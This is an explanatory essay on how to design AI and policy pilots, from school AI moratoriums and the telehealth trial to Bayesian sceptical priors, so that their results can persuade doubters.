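# Designing AI Pilots Whose Results Can Persuade Sceptics

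## What a pilot is and whom it has to persuade

An AI pilot is a deployment of an AI system, limited in place and time, that a school district, hospital or public agency runs before deciding on wider use. The pilot's sponsor, the body that runs it, usually wants it to succeed. People who doubted the AI beforehand know this and often dismiss a favourable result. Whether they have good reason to depends largely on the design: who chose what to measure, who measured it, what the sponsor compared the AI with, and what the sponsor had promised to do about a bad result.

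Schools are the clearest recent case. In the first days of September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that produces text or images on request. New York announced a one-year moratorium on student use from 2-K, the city's programme for two-year-olds, through eighth grade, which covers nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the system (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). Los Angeles went further and now blocks all generative AI tools on students' laptops and tablets (Dale, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, 2026). Its ban runs through the 2026–27 school year while the district reviews its policies (Merod, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*, 2026). Miami-Dade, in Florida, had already given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high-school students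 (Accelerate, *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test*, 2026).

None of the three districts had much evidence to go on. Accelerate, an American organisation that commissions evaluations of classroom software, cites a 2026 review by Stanford researchers of more than 800 papers on AI in schools. Twenty of the papers offered strong causal evidence, meaning good grounds for thinking that the tool itself changed what students learned, and none of those twenty studies took place in American schools. New York and Los Angeles had also changed course before, blocking ChatGPT within weeks of its release in late 2022 and softening their positions during 2023 (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Findings about learning seem unlikely to have driven so many changes in under four years.

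### What counts as a pilot

The British government faced a version of this problem a generation earlier. Its departments began piloting new policies in large numbers after 1997, and the Cabinet Office set up a panel to find out how well they did it. The panel gathered details of 123 past and planned pilots from nine departments and interviewed civil servants and three ministers. In the panel's report, *Trying It Out*, Jowell (2003) proposed keeping the word "pilot" for rigorous early evaluations of a policy before national roll-out, while the policy is "still open to adjustment".

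The second condition is harder to meet. Jowell found that departments had used the name for exercises that were "patently not pilots", because ministers had already fixed both the policy and how to deliver it. These policies were often evaluated, and the findings might prove useful later, but no finding could have changed the decision. Other trials left the decision open but used methods too weak to show whether the policy worked, as some of the government's own researchers admitted. Jowell recommended not running a pilot at all if the policy is already "cast in stone".

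Jowell also distinguishes impact pilots, which test whether a policy has its intended effect, from process pilots, which explore how best to deliver it. Many pilots do both, and sponsors have other purposes too, some of them political. But the disputes over AI in classrooms are mostly about effects, so impact pilots matter most here.

Under this definition, a district that blocks AI for every student is not running a pilot, because it has no students whose progress with AI it could measure. Neither is a district that gives all its students a chatbot at once, because it has no students without one to compare them with. New York has left room for five small pilots with some high-school students, and a review body will report on them. The city also promises a year of study on AI use by younger children, but nearly 600,000 of them won't be using the tools, so it will have to rely mostly on evidence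 from elsewhere.

### The 60-school pilot

Suppose a city is considering buying an AI maths tutor for all its schools, but the teachers' union and a parents' group have doubts. The city runs a trial in 60 schools for one school year. It draws lots to choose 30 schools that get the tutor, and the other 30 carry on as before. At the end of the year, an evaluator, meaning whoever measures and reports the effects, compares the two sets of schools. The outcome, meaning what the city will judge the tutor on, is how much maths the pupils know. The measure, meaning how that outcome is recorded, is a maths test.

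The 30 schools without the tutor are the comparison group. Pupils in every school will know more maths in June than in September because they have had a year of lessons, so the city needs to know how much they would have learned without the tutor. Accounting for this can greatly reduce a programme's estimated effect. Jowell describes a British programme of the late 1990s, the New Deal for Lone Parents, in which personal advisers helped single parents on benefits to find work. Many participants found jobs, and without a comparison group a sponsor could have claimed all of them. Researchers compared parents whom the programme had invited with parents it had not yet invited, and estimated that only about 20 per cent of the jobs were additional to those that people would have found anyway.

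In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the AI and who goes into the comparison group. The invented city drew lots, while the New Deal researchers used digits in people's National Insurance numbers, which worked just as well. Random assignment prevents enthusiasm from affecting who gets the AI. If headteachers could volunteer for the tutor, the keenest and best-organised schools would probably come forward, and their pupils might have done better even without it. With enough schools and a fair draw, such advantages tend to even out. The alternative is matching, as when Accelerate's evaluators compare students who used a tool with similar students who did not. Matching can work well, but it balances only the characteristics that have been recorded.

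The city finds a gain of 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.25. A standard deviation is a unit based on how widely results normally vary between people. On a test where scores follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of pupils score within one standard deviation of the average. The effect is the difference between the two groups divided by this unit:

effect = (average score with the tutor − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation

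On a test with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, a gain of 0.15 standard deviations is 15 points. A pupil who would have ranked 50th from the bottom in a typical hundred would now rank about 56th. That is a modest improvement for one pupil, but it might be worth paying for across a whole city.

The 95% interval is the range of effects compatible with the data by the usual statistical convention. It allows for the fact that a different draw of schools would have produced a somewhat different figure. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. The interval's half-width is 0.10, which is 1.96 times the standard error, so the standard error is about 0.05. If the city could repeat the whole exercise many times, about 95 in every 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. This is not quite the same as a 95% probability that the true effect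 lies between 0.05 and 0.25. That probability would also depend on what one believed before the pilot, and the city and its critics disagree about that. Still, the whole interval lies above zero, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation of the gain.

The results have not persuaded the union or the parents. The union doubts that the tutor was responsible, because the 30 schools also got a good deal of attention from the city, which may have raised the scores. It also suspects the city of wanting larger classes, and thinks the city would have announced good news whatever happened. The parents' group is willing to believe that scores rose, but doubts that the children can do the maths with the tutor switched off. It cares at least as much about whether they will still persevere with a hard problem on their own. Some of its members also object to a company holding any records of their children.

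### Four kinds of disagreement

All of these people could accept the city's arithmetic. The interval accounts for chance, but most of their disagreement with the city has little to do with chance. They disagree about the facts, which outcomes matter, whether to trust the people running the pilot, and matters of principle. All four disagreements appear in the real argument in New York, often in the same speech.

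The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, raised the question of fact when he announced the moratorium, saying he had "yet to see a study" showing that AI benefits children in elementary and middle school (transcript, NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). A pilot with a sound comparison group can test whether AI helps these children learn, at least for one tool, in one set of schools, over one year. Someone who doubts the tutor only on this ground should adjust their view when the result comes in, by an amount that depends on how strong the doubt was and how precise the result is.

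The schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, made a different point, arguing that children learn by wrestling with hard problems and getting them wrong, and that this struggle "isn't a flaw in the system". If the invented tutor raised test scores by sparing pupils that struggle, the city would count as a success what Samuels would count as a loss, and a more precise estimate of the test-score gain would not bring them closer to agreement. It might help if the evaluator also recorded how long pupils persist with an unfamiliar problem without help, and gave critics a say in choosing that measure. If scores rose and persistence fell, people would still have to decide which matters more, but they would at least be arguing about the same two numbers.

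Disputes about the evidence are partly disputes about trust. Mayor Mamdani acknowledges that favourable studies exist but declines to count those "sponsored by the very corporations that stand to profit". Public officials face suspicion too. News 12 New York quotes Mamdani's complaint that the previous administration let AI into schools without "genuine engagement". In Los Angeles, the district launched its own AI platform, Ed, in March 2024, and the platform later failed, as Blume (2026) notes in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*. A parent who remembers Ed has some reason to discount whatever the district reports next.

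A sponsor can reduce distrust if it acts before the results exist. Jowell advised that pilots must be free of any pressure, "real or perceived", to deliver good news, and that the ministers and officials closest to a policy should consider keeping their distance from decisions about a pilot's methods and the release of its findings. Perceived pressure matters because an honest evaluation that looks like the sponsor's own work will persuade few of the people who distrust the sponsor, however good its methods are.

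Mamdani said that families deserve to know that technology companies will not mine their children's data. Some of that worry is factual, and an auditor can check what a company stores and whom it sells the data to. But a parent may also object on principle to any company collecting such records from children, whatever it does with them. A gain of 0.15 in maths does not answer that objection, and neither would a gain of 1.5.

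Governments can deal with objections of principle by other means, and Florida has chosen consent. On 16 September 2026 the state's Board of Education approved new AI requirements for school districts, according to WLRN's *Florida approves statewide AI rules for K-12 schools and colleges* (2026). The rule, the Florida Department of Education's *Internet Safety Policy*, applies to Miami-Dade along with every other district in the state. By 1 July 2027 each district must tell parents which AI teaching tools it has approved. Where children use a tool directly, parents must be able to opt their child in, and the district must offer those who do not a comparable alternative without AI. This meets the objection of parents who want their own children left out. It does less for someone who thinks that the company should not be collecting any child's data. (It also complicates later pilots, because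 children whose parents opt in may differ from the rest. Evaluators would do well to draw lots among the children who have opted in.)

### Sceptics and opponents

So a pilot does not have to persuade everybody. A sceptic doubts the sponsor's claims but could be moved by evidence. An opponent wants the deployment stopped, for reasons that evidence may or may not address. Someone can be both, campaigning against the tutor while remaining open to changing their mind about it. The labels also don't fit whole organisations. The invented parents' group includes people who worry about unaided maths and people who object to the data, and the city would be wrong to treat them as one party.

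New York's real parents look similarly mixed. According to *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026), the school system's first AI guidelines, issued in March 2026, restricted nothing, and parents had to organise a campaign to get the moratorium. One leading group called itself Parents for A.I. Caution, which sounds more sceptical than outright opposed. Advocates asked for a two-year moratorium and got one year. Samuels also acknowledged people who think there is "no place for AI in a classroom", and it is not obvious what pilot results could persuade them.

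Sceptics sometimes change their minds. Accelerate quotes a teacher in Newark who began the school year worried that AI would harm pupils' cognitive development, but was persuaded otherwise after watching a class improve its use of textual evidence with a writing tool, Quill. This is only one teacher, quoted by an organisation with an interest in the subject, and there was no comparison group. Still, the case suggests that evidence weaker than a randomised trial can persuade people when they have gathered it themselves. Jowell makes the fairly modest claim that solid results from a British pilot of information packs for house sellers helped to "placate some of its opponents".

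Asking people before the pilot starts what result would change their mind is a practical way to tell sceptics from immovable opponents. In the invented 60-school pilot, the union would probably accept a gain over a comparison group that had received just as much attention, if an evaluator outside the city's control reported it. Most of the parents could also name a result, perhaps a gain on a test that pupils sit without the tutor. The parents who object to the data could not name one, and the city would do better to offer their children maths lessons without the tutor than a larger trial.

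## Why pilots rarely settle disputes

The sponsor should also have to say what result would make it drop the deployment. Many sponsors would struggle to answer, because they run pilots for reasons other than deciding whether to go ahead.

Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015), in *The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences*, traced these reasons through three pilot programmes that England's Department of Health launched in the mid-2000s. They interviewed 31 officials, evaluators and local managers and read more than 50 policy documents to work out who had decided what, and when. The sample is small and comes from one department. It also probably shows piloting at its more respectable end, because the Department commissioned academics outside government to evaluate all three programmes, two of the evaluations included randomised trials, and officials were comfortable discussing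 the programmes.

### Four reasons for running a pilot

Ettelt and colleagues identified four purposes for pilots. A sponsor pilots as an experiment to find out whether a policy works. It pilots for early implementation when it has settled on the policy and wants to start it somewhere. A demonstration shows other places how to run the policy well, "like the expert chef doing a cooking demonstration". A sponsor may also pilot for learning, when a policy is still half-formed and nobody is sure how to run it.

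These purposes rest on assumptions that cannot all hold at once. An experiment assumes genuine uncertainty about whether the new arrangement beats the old one, which trial researchers call equipoise, and it needs a comparison group that doesn't get the new arrangement. Early implementation assumes that the question is settled, and the sponsor wants enough sites to make a real start on national roll-out. For a demonstration, the sponsor picks its most capable sites, whose results are a poor guide to ordinary ones. Staff who are learning how to run something need to change it as they go, and then the evaluator can't be sure what produced the effect.

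The city in the invented 60-school pilot drew lots to decide which schools got the maths tutor, as an experimenter would. If it had wanted a demonstration, it would have picked its 30 best-run schools. If it had wanted to learn how the tutor fits into a lesson, it might have started with five schools and let the teachers rearrange things every few weeks. Any of these could be a sensible use of money, but only the draw does much to answer the union's question of whether the tutor raised the scores.

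The officials whom Ettelt and colleagues studied mostly did not choose between purposes for a pilot. They seemed to assume that one programme could serve several, and they treated labels such as "pathfinder", "trailblazer" and "demonstrator" as more or less interchangeable. The vagueness may have been useful, because a local manager who wants money to improve services has little reason to volunteer for an experiment that might show the improvement to be worthless. Participants in a seminar at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine suggested that professionals may object less to a proposal if officials present it as a pilot, according to *Policy Pilots and Evaluation* (2013), a report by the school's Policy Innovation Research Unit (PIRU). That can win a sceptic's consent for a year, but the sceptic will have good reason to feel cheated if officials had already decided on the roll-out.

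### Two programmes that changed course

Individual Budgets, which began in 2006 in thirteen local authorities, gave people who needed social care a sum of money to spend on services they chose. Until then, the council had chosen for them. The evaluators ran a randomised trial among the clients. Less than a year in, a new minister, Ivan Lewis, told a conference that individual budgets would soon become national policy.

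The trial continued anyway. Council staff now had to prepare to offer budgets to everyone while explaining to people in the comparison group why they had to wait six months for theirs. The evaluators could still produce a sound estimate, but the programme was no longer a pilot under Jowell's definition, and anyone who had doubted the policy could see that.

In the Partnerships for Older People Projects, the Department kept the decision open but changed the question. Twenty-nine local partnerships set up more than 600 projects meant to keep older people healthy and out of hospital. The Department first wanted an evaluation to explore which sorts of project suited which places, and it chose a team that proposed case studies. It then asked that team to measure whether the programme as a whole had worked.

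By then the evaluators could no longer select a comparison group, so they built one from the British Household Panel Survey, a long-running national survey. A sceptic could fairly object that people in the survey may differ from people who joined the projects. It is also unclear which intervention the measured effect would be attributed to, since even the 146 "core" projects had little in common beyond their aim. Ettelt and colleagues could not establish why the Department changed its mind, but they think it may have needed hard figures on outcomes to get money from the Treasury.

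### The telehealth trial

The third programme, the Whole System Demonstrators, had a budget of £30 million, and its sponsor most clearly intended to persuade people. It tested two technologies in Cornwall, Kent and Newham. With telehealth, patients with diabetes, heart failure or chronic lung disease took readings at home, such as their weight or blood glucose, and sent them to nurses who watched for signs of trouble. Telecare used sensors and alarms to keep people with social care needs safe at home. The trial covered 6,191 people from 238 general practices, and the practices whose patients got the technology first were chosen at random.

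Doctors had been slow to take up telehealth, and the Department hoped that a large randomised trial would convince them. *Policy experiments* (Ettelt and Mays, 2013) quotes one official as saying, "What is going to persuade them? Proper evaluated evidence." Officials also hoped that robust evidence could end the debate "once and for all". Yet while the trial was running, the Department paid for a network that encouraged local health bodies to consider investing in the technology. Some managers at the three sites had applied expecting to show others how to do telehealth well, but found themselves in an experiment whose rules excluded their existing users.

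The first results came in December 2011 in a Department of Health leaflet, *Whole System Demonstrator Programme* (2011). It gave headline percentages without confidence intervals or underlying rates, and announced a campaign to bring the technologies to three million people. Six months later, *Effect of telehealth on use of secondary care and mortality* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2012) presented the evaluators' own analysis of the telehealth half. In March 2013, *Cost effectiveness of telehealth for patients with long term conditions* (Henderson, Knapp and colleagues, 2013) compared what telehealth cost with what patients gained.

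| Result over 12 months | Department's headline, 2011 | Evaluators' papers, 2012 and 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 45% lower | 4.6% of telehealth patients, 8.3% of comparison group |
| Emergency admissions | 20% lower | 0.54 against 0.68 per person; not significant after adjusting for patients' characteristics |
| Planned admissions | 14% lower | No significant difference |
| Hospital costs | 8% lower | £188 less per person; not significant |
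| Patients admitted at all (the trial's main outcome) | Not given | 42.9% against 48.2% |
| Cost of a year of healthy life gained | Not given | £92,000 |

The Department's arithmetic was mostly right. A fall in mortality from 8.3 to 4.6 per cent is a fall of 45 per cent, or roughly 70 deaths among 1,570 telehealth patients against roughly 130 among 1,584 in the comparison group. The evaluators also thought the difference was very unlikely to be chance. However, the headlines gave no sign of how certain each number was. They presented the 8 per cent saving in hospital costs as if it were as certain as the fall in deaths, but the 95% interval for costs, after adjustment, ran from £629 less per patient to £228 more. The leaflet also left out the share of patients admitted to hospital, the outcome the evaluators had designed the trial around. That share fell by about 11 per cent, whereas the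 evaluators had planned the trial to detect a fall of 17.5 per cent.

The published paper also showed an unexplained rise in emergency admissions in the comparison group, from 0.13 per person in the quarter before patients joined to 0.18 in the quarter after. If the evaluators left out the first three months, the difference in the share of patients admitted was no longer significant in any of their models. Steventon and Bardsley (2012) suggested in *The impact of telehealth on use of hospital care and mortality*, a summary for general readers, that some patients had become anxious on learning that their condition warranted a place in a trial, especially if they then got no equipment. Or clinicians who visited to recruit them may have found new problems. Recruiters also often knew which group a practice was in, so they may have signed up slightly different patients for each. None of this accounts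 for the gap in deaths, which was large and remained after adjustment for patients' predicted risk of emergency admission. It does make 45 per cent an unreliable forecast for anywhere else. The Department had expressed "confidence that the results are transferable", because the three sites used different equipment, while Steventon and Bardsley warned that telehealth might have different effects in routine practice.

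The cost results were worse for the sponsor. Health economists measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, where a year in full health counts as one and a year in poorer health as less. Henderson and colleagues found that telehealth patients gained 0.012 QALYs more than the comparison group, about four days of full health, and that each QALY gained cost £92,000. NICE, the body that advises the NHS on value for money, recommended a limit of £30,000. Telehealth had an 11 per cent chance of meeting that limit.

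In late 2012, before the final cost figure came out, Jeremy Hunt, the Health Secretary, started a roll-out in which seven "pathfinder" organisations would sign contracts for 100,000 people, according to the Department of Health and Social Care. Earlier that year, researchers at the London School of Economics had reported a preliminary cost of £88,000 per QALY. When the final figure came out, the Department told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that the whole study had shown a 45 per cent fall in deaths. It added that the trial had been too small and too expensive to deliver the savings, which would come "at scale".

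That argument had some basis. Henderson and colleagues estimated that the cost would drop to £12,000 per QALY if equipment prices fell by 80 per cent and the monitoring centres ran at full capacity, but nobody had tested this in practice. Family doctors were the people the trial was meant to persuade, and Beth McCarron-Nash, a member of the committee that represents them, told Pulse that if a pilot shows something is not effective, the answer "isn't just to continue regardless". Both sides could now cite a cost estimate from the same programme.

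The roll-out then stalled, though the evidence may have had little to do with it. Digital Health's *3ML pathfinder programme under review* (2013) reported that NHS England, which had taken over the scheme, was reviewing it by October 2013, and that one of its directors blamed a reorganisation that had left key staff "in the wrong place". NHS England (2014) later replaced the campaign with a programme of practical help for professionals who wanted to buy and use telehealth and telecare, but still credited the old campaign with going some way towards making "a clear case" for them.

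### Why sponsors find it hard to lose

In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that a government that has committed itself in advance to a reform's success will struggle to accept bad news about it, and is therefore unlikely to run a true experiment. Officials who have told the public that a policy works risk their reputations if it fails, and by the time the findings arrive, suppliers and staff may have a stake in the policy too. According to PIRU, one former insider told the 2013 seminar that ministers would often announce a pilot and its national roll-out at the same time. Others blamed the press for treating a change of mind as weakness.

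If Campbell was right, governments committed to a reform should run worse pilots of it. Vaganay (2014), in *Evidence-based policy or policy-based evidence?*, tested this on more than 230 evaluations of pilots and experiments that four British departments commissioned between 1997 and 2010. Pilots were significantly shorter when the government had publicly committed to the reform. But commitment had no significant effect on which places the departments picked, so there was no sign that ministers were steering pilots towards places where they would look good. Vaganay also did not find that commitment distorted how evaluators reported outcomes, although that part is based on a close reading of only six reports.

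This is fairly reassuring evidence against the cynical view that sponsors simply rig their pilots. Vaganay thinks that sponsorship distorts these evaluations less than it distorts drug companies' trials. But poor reports hampered the work, and the four departments did not include the Department of Health. A short pilot can also mislead without anybody cheating, since some effects fade after the first months and others take longer to appear. In the invented city, a gain measured after one term might come mostly from novelty.

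A sponsor may also gain from a pilot that did not achieve its purpose. Checkland and colleagues (2021) distinguish programme success, where a pilot is carried out properly and meets its goals, from political success, where it brings its sponsors some advantage, such as better electoral prospects or the silencing of opposition. They applied the distinction to the NHS Vanguards, a £329 million programme that ran for three years from 2015 and tried out closer cooperation between hospitals, family doctors and other services. According to ANZSOG's *Judging success in policy pilots* (2022), they concluded from 29 interviews and a study of policy documents that the programme had served political objectives beyond its original ones. Later NHS documents referred to the Vanguards as a success. Whether that was fair depends on which kind of success was meant and from whose point of view, and Checkland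 and colleagues want anyone who judges a pilot to state both. Sceptics can easily confuse the two kinds, because a sponsor can silence its critics without persuading them.

### AI pilots in British government

Some of this is happening again with AI. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, published a briefing by Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies on claims that AI makes public services more productive. The government has estimated the possible gains at up to £45 billion a year. Imogen Parker, an associate director at the institute, set out the findings in *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026). Most studies measure time saved but don't show that anyone received a better service. Few count the technology's lifetime cost. Some ask staff to estimate how much time AI saved them but give them no way to say that a task took longer. Researchers rarely return to a pilot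 after it ends, and positive figures get the headlines.

Public sector AI closely resembles telehealth in its costs and headlines. Markson (2026), in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, reported the institute's warning that a single estimate can influence decisions to spend billions. Two weeks after the briefing, a government minister repeated the £45 billion figure when answering a question in the House of Lords about AI and efficiency (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Public Sector*, 2026). The minister kept the honest qualification "up to", but gave no lower end of the range in the part of the answer about the figure.

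The AI Exemplars, a set of AI projects across British government that the Prime Minister backed in 2025, are a more open case. Their sponsors called the programme "test-and-learn" from the outset. The central government team that supported the projects described the results in the Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (June 2026). The unflattering lessons were that teams found it hard to show value early, had trouble with procurement and data, and often repeated one another's work. The government is now moving to a smaller number of large projects.

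All these lessons concern how to expand AI, and the account mentions no project that a department dropped because the tool did not help. Its evidence of success is mainly that people used the programme. AI tools have summarised more than 150,000 meetings in the probation service, and an NHS fund has supported millions of scans. As with the jobs that lone parents found under the New Deal, these totals cannot show what would have happened without the programme. The Government Digital Service says that the tools reduced administrative work and helped to shorten waits for scan results, but it gives no figures for either. It also presents the Exemplars as "stepping stones" to a national AI tutoring programme without citing any effect on what pupils learned, so someone who doubted AI tutoring would have no reason to change their mind. The telehealth sponsors had at least paid for a trial whose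 results their critics could use.

### The case for piloting to learn

Sponsors can reasonably reply that learning how to do something is a legitimate aim for a pilot, and that a trial at the wrong moment can be unfair to a good idea. The English cases support them. When the Individual Budgets trial began, nobody had an established way to work out how much money each person should get, so councils had to invent one while the evaluators waited. Officials steered the councils towards a common method to save time, and some later thought they had missed a chance to try several. In the telehealth programme, the trial's rules made it harder for staff to share what they learned and adapt to local conditions, according to Telecare Aware (2012), a trade news site summarising a study of the three sites. The AI Exemplars teams had problems with contracts and data that no trial of test scores would have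 uncovered.

Participants in the PIRU seminar pointed out that voters elect governments partly for what those governments believe. On this democratic argument, a mayor who won office promising AI tutors has some right to provide them without first proving equipoise, and a pilot is a careful way to begin providing them.

The reply works as long as the sponsor does not then claim to have tested the policy. Ettelt (2014), in *Let's be honest that pilots are not just about testing*, argues that officials should explain whether they designed a pilot to promote a policy or to question it. If they mean to promote it, a randomised trial may be the wrong tool. If they talk about "what works", they should be ready to accept findings that embarrass them. A sponsor who follows this advice cannot expect critics to treat a learning pilot as proof, but those critics will at least know what the sponsor is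 asking them to believe.

The hypothetical city could also pursue the two aims one after the other. It could spend a year working out with teachers how the tutor fits into lessons in five schools, without making any claim about test scores. It could then choose at random which of 60 other schools get the tutor, and keep the design fixed. If it had already signed a contract covering every school, it would do better to say so, since the union would soon find out, and to spend the evaluation money on making the tutor work.

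## How a sceptic weighs a pilot's result

Suppose the invented city had signed no contract before its 60-school pilot, which found a gain of 0.15 standard deviations (95% interval 0.05 to 0.25). That interval reflects only the results from those 60 schools. Someone who doubted the tutor also knows, or thinks they know, how earlier classroom software turned out, and has no reason to disregard that when judging the pilot.

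In Bayesian statistics, the sceptic writes down what they believed before the pilot as a probability distribution, called the prior. They then use Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities, to combine the prior with the pilot's data. The result is a new distribution, the posterior, which is what they ought to believe afterwards. The more confident they were before the pilot, the more data it takes to shift their belief.

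### The sceptical prior

A drug company, a regulator and a patient start from different beliefs about the same treatment. Spiegelhalter (2004), in *Incorporating Bayesian Ideas into Health-Care Evaluation*, therefore recommends analysing a trial with several priors and reporting the result under each. One of them is the sceptical prior, a bell curve centred on no effect. Its width depends on how large an effect the sceptic considers plausible.

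Spiegelhalter and two colleagues had earlier proposed a way to set the width. Investigators plan a trial around the effect they hope to find, and a reasonable sceptic might give only a 5% chance to an effect at least that large. If the invented city had hoped for a gain of 0.20, this sceptic would be 95% sure that the true effect lay between −0.24 and 0.24. They would think the tutor as likely to help as to harm, and would expect any effect to be small.

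Spiegelhalter describes a British cancer trial, begun in 1990, in which a sceptical prior had practical consequences. The trial compared the usual radiotherapy for lung cancer with CHART, a schedule of three small doses a day for twelve consecutive days. The doctors taking part were enthusiastic about CHART, but specialists who had declined to join openly doubted it. Each year the trial's monitoring committee calculated what a sceptic should believe given the data.

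In 1992, with 256 patients in the trial, the death rate under CHART looked 45 per cent lower than under the usual treatment. The sceptic's estimate of the reduction was 21 per cent. By the final analysis of 563 patients, the estimate from the data alone had shrunk to 24 per cent, while the sceptic's had barely moved, to 19 per cent. The sceptical prior gave the better forecast in this trial, because early estimates based on few deaths can easily overstate the benefit.

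In a companion trial on head and neck cancers, CHART showed no strong benefit, so the committee asked instead whether the data should persuade an enthusiast to give up on it, and found that they should. Spiegelhalter's rule for both cases is to stop a trial once its results would convince a reasonable adversary. For a city with a disappointing pilot, that adversary would be its own education department.

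### How doubtful someone must be to stay unconvinced

A fair complaint about priors is that anybody can choose one that gives the answer they want. The city and the union could spend longer arguing about the union's prior than about the tutor. In 1950 the British statistician I. J. Good suggested a way round this, which Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021) recount in *Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*. He ran Bayes' theorem backwards, from a person's reaction to the evidence to the prior they must have held, so nobody has to agree on a prior in advance. Suppose someone who claims extra-sensory perception correctly guesses three random digits from 0 to 9. The chance of doing this by luck is one in a thousand. A listener who still thinks the power less likely than not must have put the odds against it at more than a thousand to one before the test.

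Matthews (2018), in *Beyond 'significance'*, does the same for 95% intervals. The paper shows how to calculate how narrow a sceptical prior must be for the sceptic to remain unconvinced, meaning that their 95% range after the pilot still includes zero.

The derivation needs only school algebra. Call the ends of the pilot's interval L and U, its midpoint m and its half-width h, so that h = (U − L)/2. Let the sceptic be 95% sure beforehand that the effect lies between −S and S. When both distributions are bell curves, Bayes' theorem weights each by its precision, and the sceptic ends up with:

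new best guess = m × S² ÷ (S² + h²)

new half-width = S × h ÷ √(S² + h²)

The sceptic is on the borderline when these two are equal, because the new range then just touches zero. Setting them equal and simplifying gives m × S = h × √(S² + h²). Squaring both sides and collecting the terms in S gives S² × (m² − h²) = h⁴. Now m² − h² is (m − h) × (m + h), which is L × U. So S = h² ÷ √(UL), or, in terms of the interval's two ends:

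S = (U − L)² ÷ (4√(UL))

Matthews calls this the scepticism limit. For the invented 60-school pilot, it is 0.20² / (4 × √0.0125), or about 0.09. Someone who was 95% sure beforehand that any effect lay within ±0.09 standard deviations can reasonably stay unconvinced, but someone who allowed for larger effects should accept that the tutor helped, provided they trust the figures.

| 95% range before the pilot | Best guess afterwards | 95% range afterwards | Chance that the tutor helps at all |
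|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 to 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 | 91% |
| −0.09 to 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.13 | 97.5% |
| −0.24 to 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.22 | 99.7% |
| No prior view | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.25 | 99.8% |

A sceptic can count as "unconvinced" here and still think the tutor probably helps. The borderline sceptic in the second row first thought the tutor as likely to harm as to help, and now sees only one chance in 40 that it does no good. They could sensibly vote to keep it. But they would expect less than half the gain that the city announced, which matters if the tutor is worth its price at 0.15 but not at 0.07.

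One way to judge whether it is reasonable to be so sure in advance is to convert the sceptic's confidence into a number of schools. A sceptic at the limit is as confident as someone who had already seen a trial in 75 similar schools find no effect at all. Spiegelhalter makes the same kind of conversion for the lung cancer trial. To resist its final result, a doctor would have needed a prior equivalent to about 700 deaths split evenly between the treatments. Spiegelhalter judged that excessive, since fewer than 500 patients had died in the trial itself.

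For the city, the answer depends on how similar tools have performed. A limit of 0.09 would be reasonable if large trials of earlier classroom software had mostly found gains of 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations, but would look obstinate if several had found 0.20. Matthews (2019), in *Moving Towards the Post p < 0.05 Era via the Analysis of Credibility*, makes a similar point about odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two groups. A ratio of about 1.5 might be entirely plausible for a new teaching method but hard to believe for an environmental cause of cancer.

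Because the formula squares the interval's width, an imprecise pilot leaves sceptics a lot of room for doubt. If a smaller pilot had found the same gain of 0.15 with an interval from 0.01 to 0.29, the city could still have announced a statistically significant result. But the limit would have been 0.36, so even a sceptic who had allowed for quite large effects could have remained unconvinced. Matthews would say that this result lacks "intrinsic credibility" because the estimate is smaller than the limit. Without other evidence, one would need to have already believed in effects more than twice as large as the one observed to find the result convincing. The 60-school result does have intrinsic credibility, since 0.15 is larger than its limit of 0.09. With 120 schools and the same gain, the limit would fall to about 0.04.

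Repeated trials also leave a sceptic less room for doubt. Held and colleagues apply the formula to RECOVERY, a trial that gave corticosteroids to hospital patients with COVID-19. A sceptic could reject its finding only if they believed the drugs were unlikely to cut the odds of death by more than 16 per cent. Adding six other trials lowered that figure to about 12 per cent.

Matthews concedes that a sceptic can dismiss any evidence by choosing a narrow enough prior. The formula cannot prevent this, but the sceptic then has to give a number and defend it. The formula also assumes bell curves and that the sceptic considers zero effect most likely, which would not suit a parent who expects the tutor to do harm. It does not address the objection of a parent who thinks the test measured the wrong thing.

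### When the sceptic distrusts the sponsor

So far we have assumed the city's figures are accurate, but the union distrusts them. The effect of this distrust is easiest to see in a simpler model, where the tutor either works or doesn't and the city reports either success or failure. Both the pilot and the model's numbers are invented.

A sceptic gives the tutor a 10% chance of working. An honestly run pilot has an 80% chance of a positive result if the tutor works and a 5% chance if it doesn't, which are common design standards for a trial. Among 1,000 such tutors, pilots would give positive results for 80 of the 100 that work and, by chance, for 45 of the 900 that don't. Since 80 of these 125 positive results are correct, a positive result should raise the sceptic's estimate from 10% to 64%. The other 36% are false alarms. Spiegelhalter cites the same calculation by the statistician Simon,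 who used it in 1994 as a warning about positive clinical trials.

Now suppose the sceptic suspects a 30% chance that the city would report success whatever happened. Of the 100 tutors that work, 30 would be reported as successes regardless and 56 of the other 70 would succeed in their pilots, for a total of 86. Of the 900 that don't work, 270 would be reported as successes regardless and about 32 more would succeed by luck, for a total of 302. Only 86 of these 388 reported successes are for tutors that work, so a reported success raises the sceptic's estimate that the tutor works from 10% to 22%.

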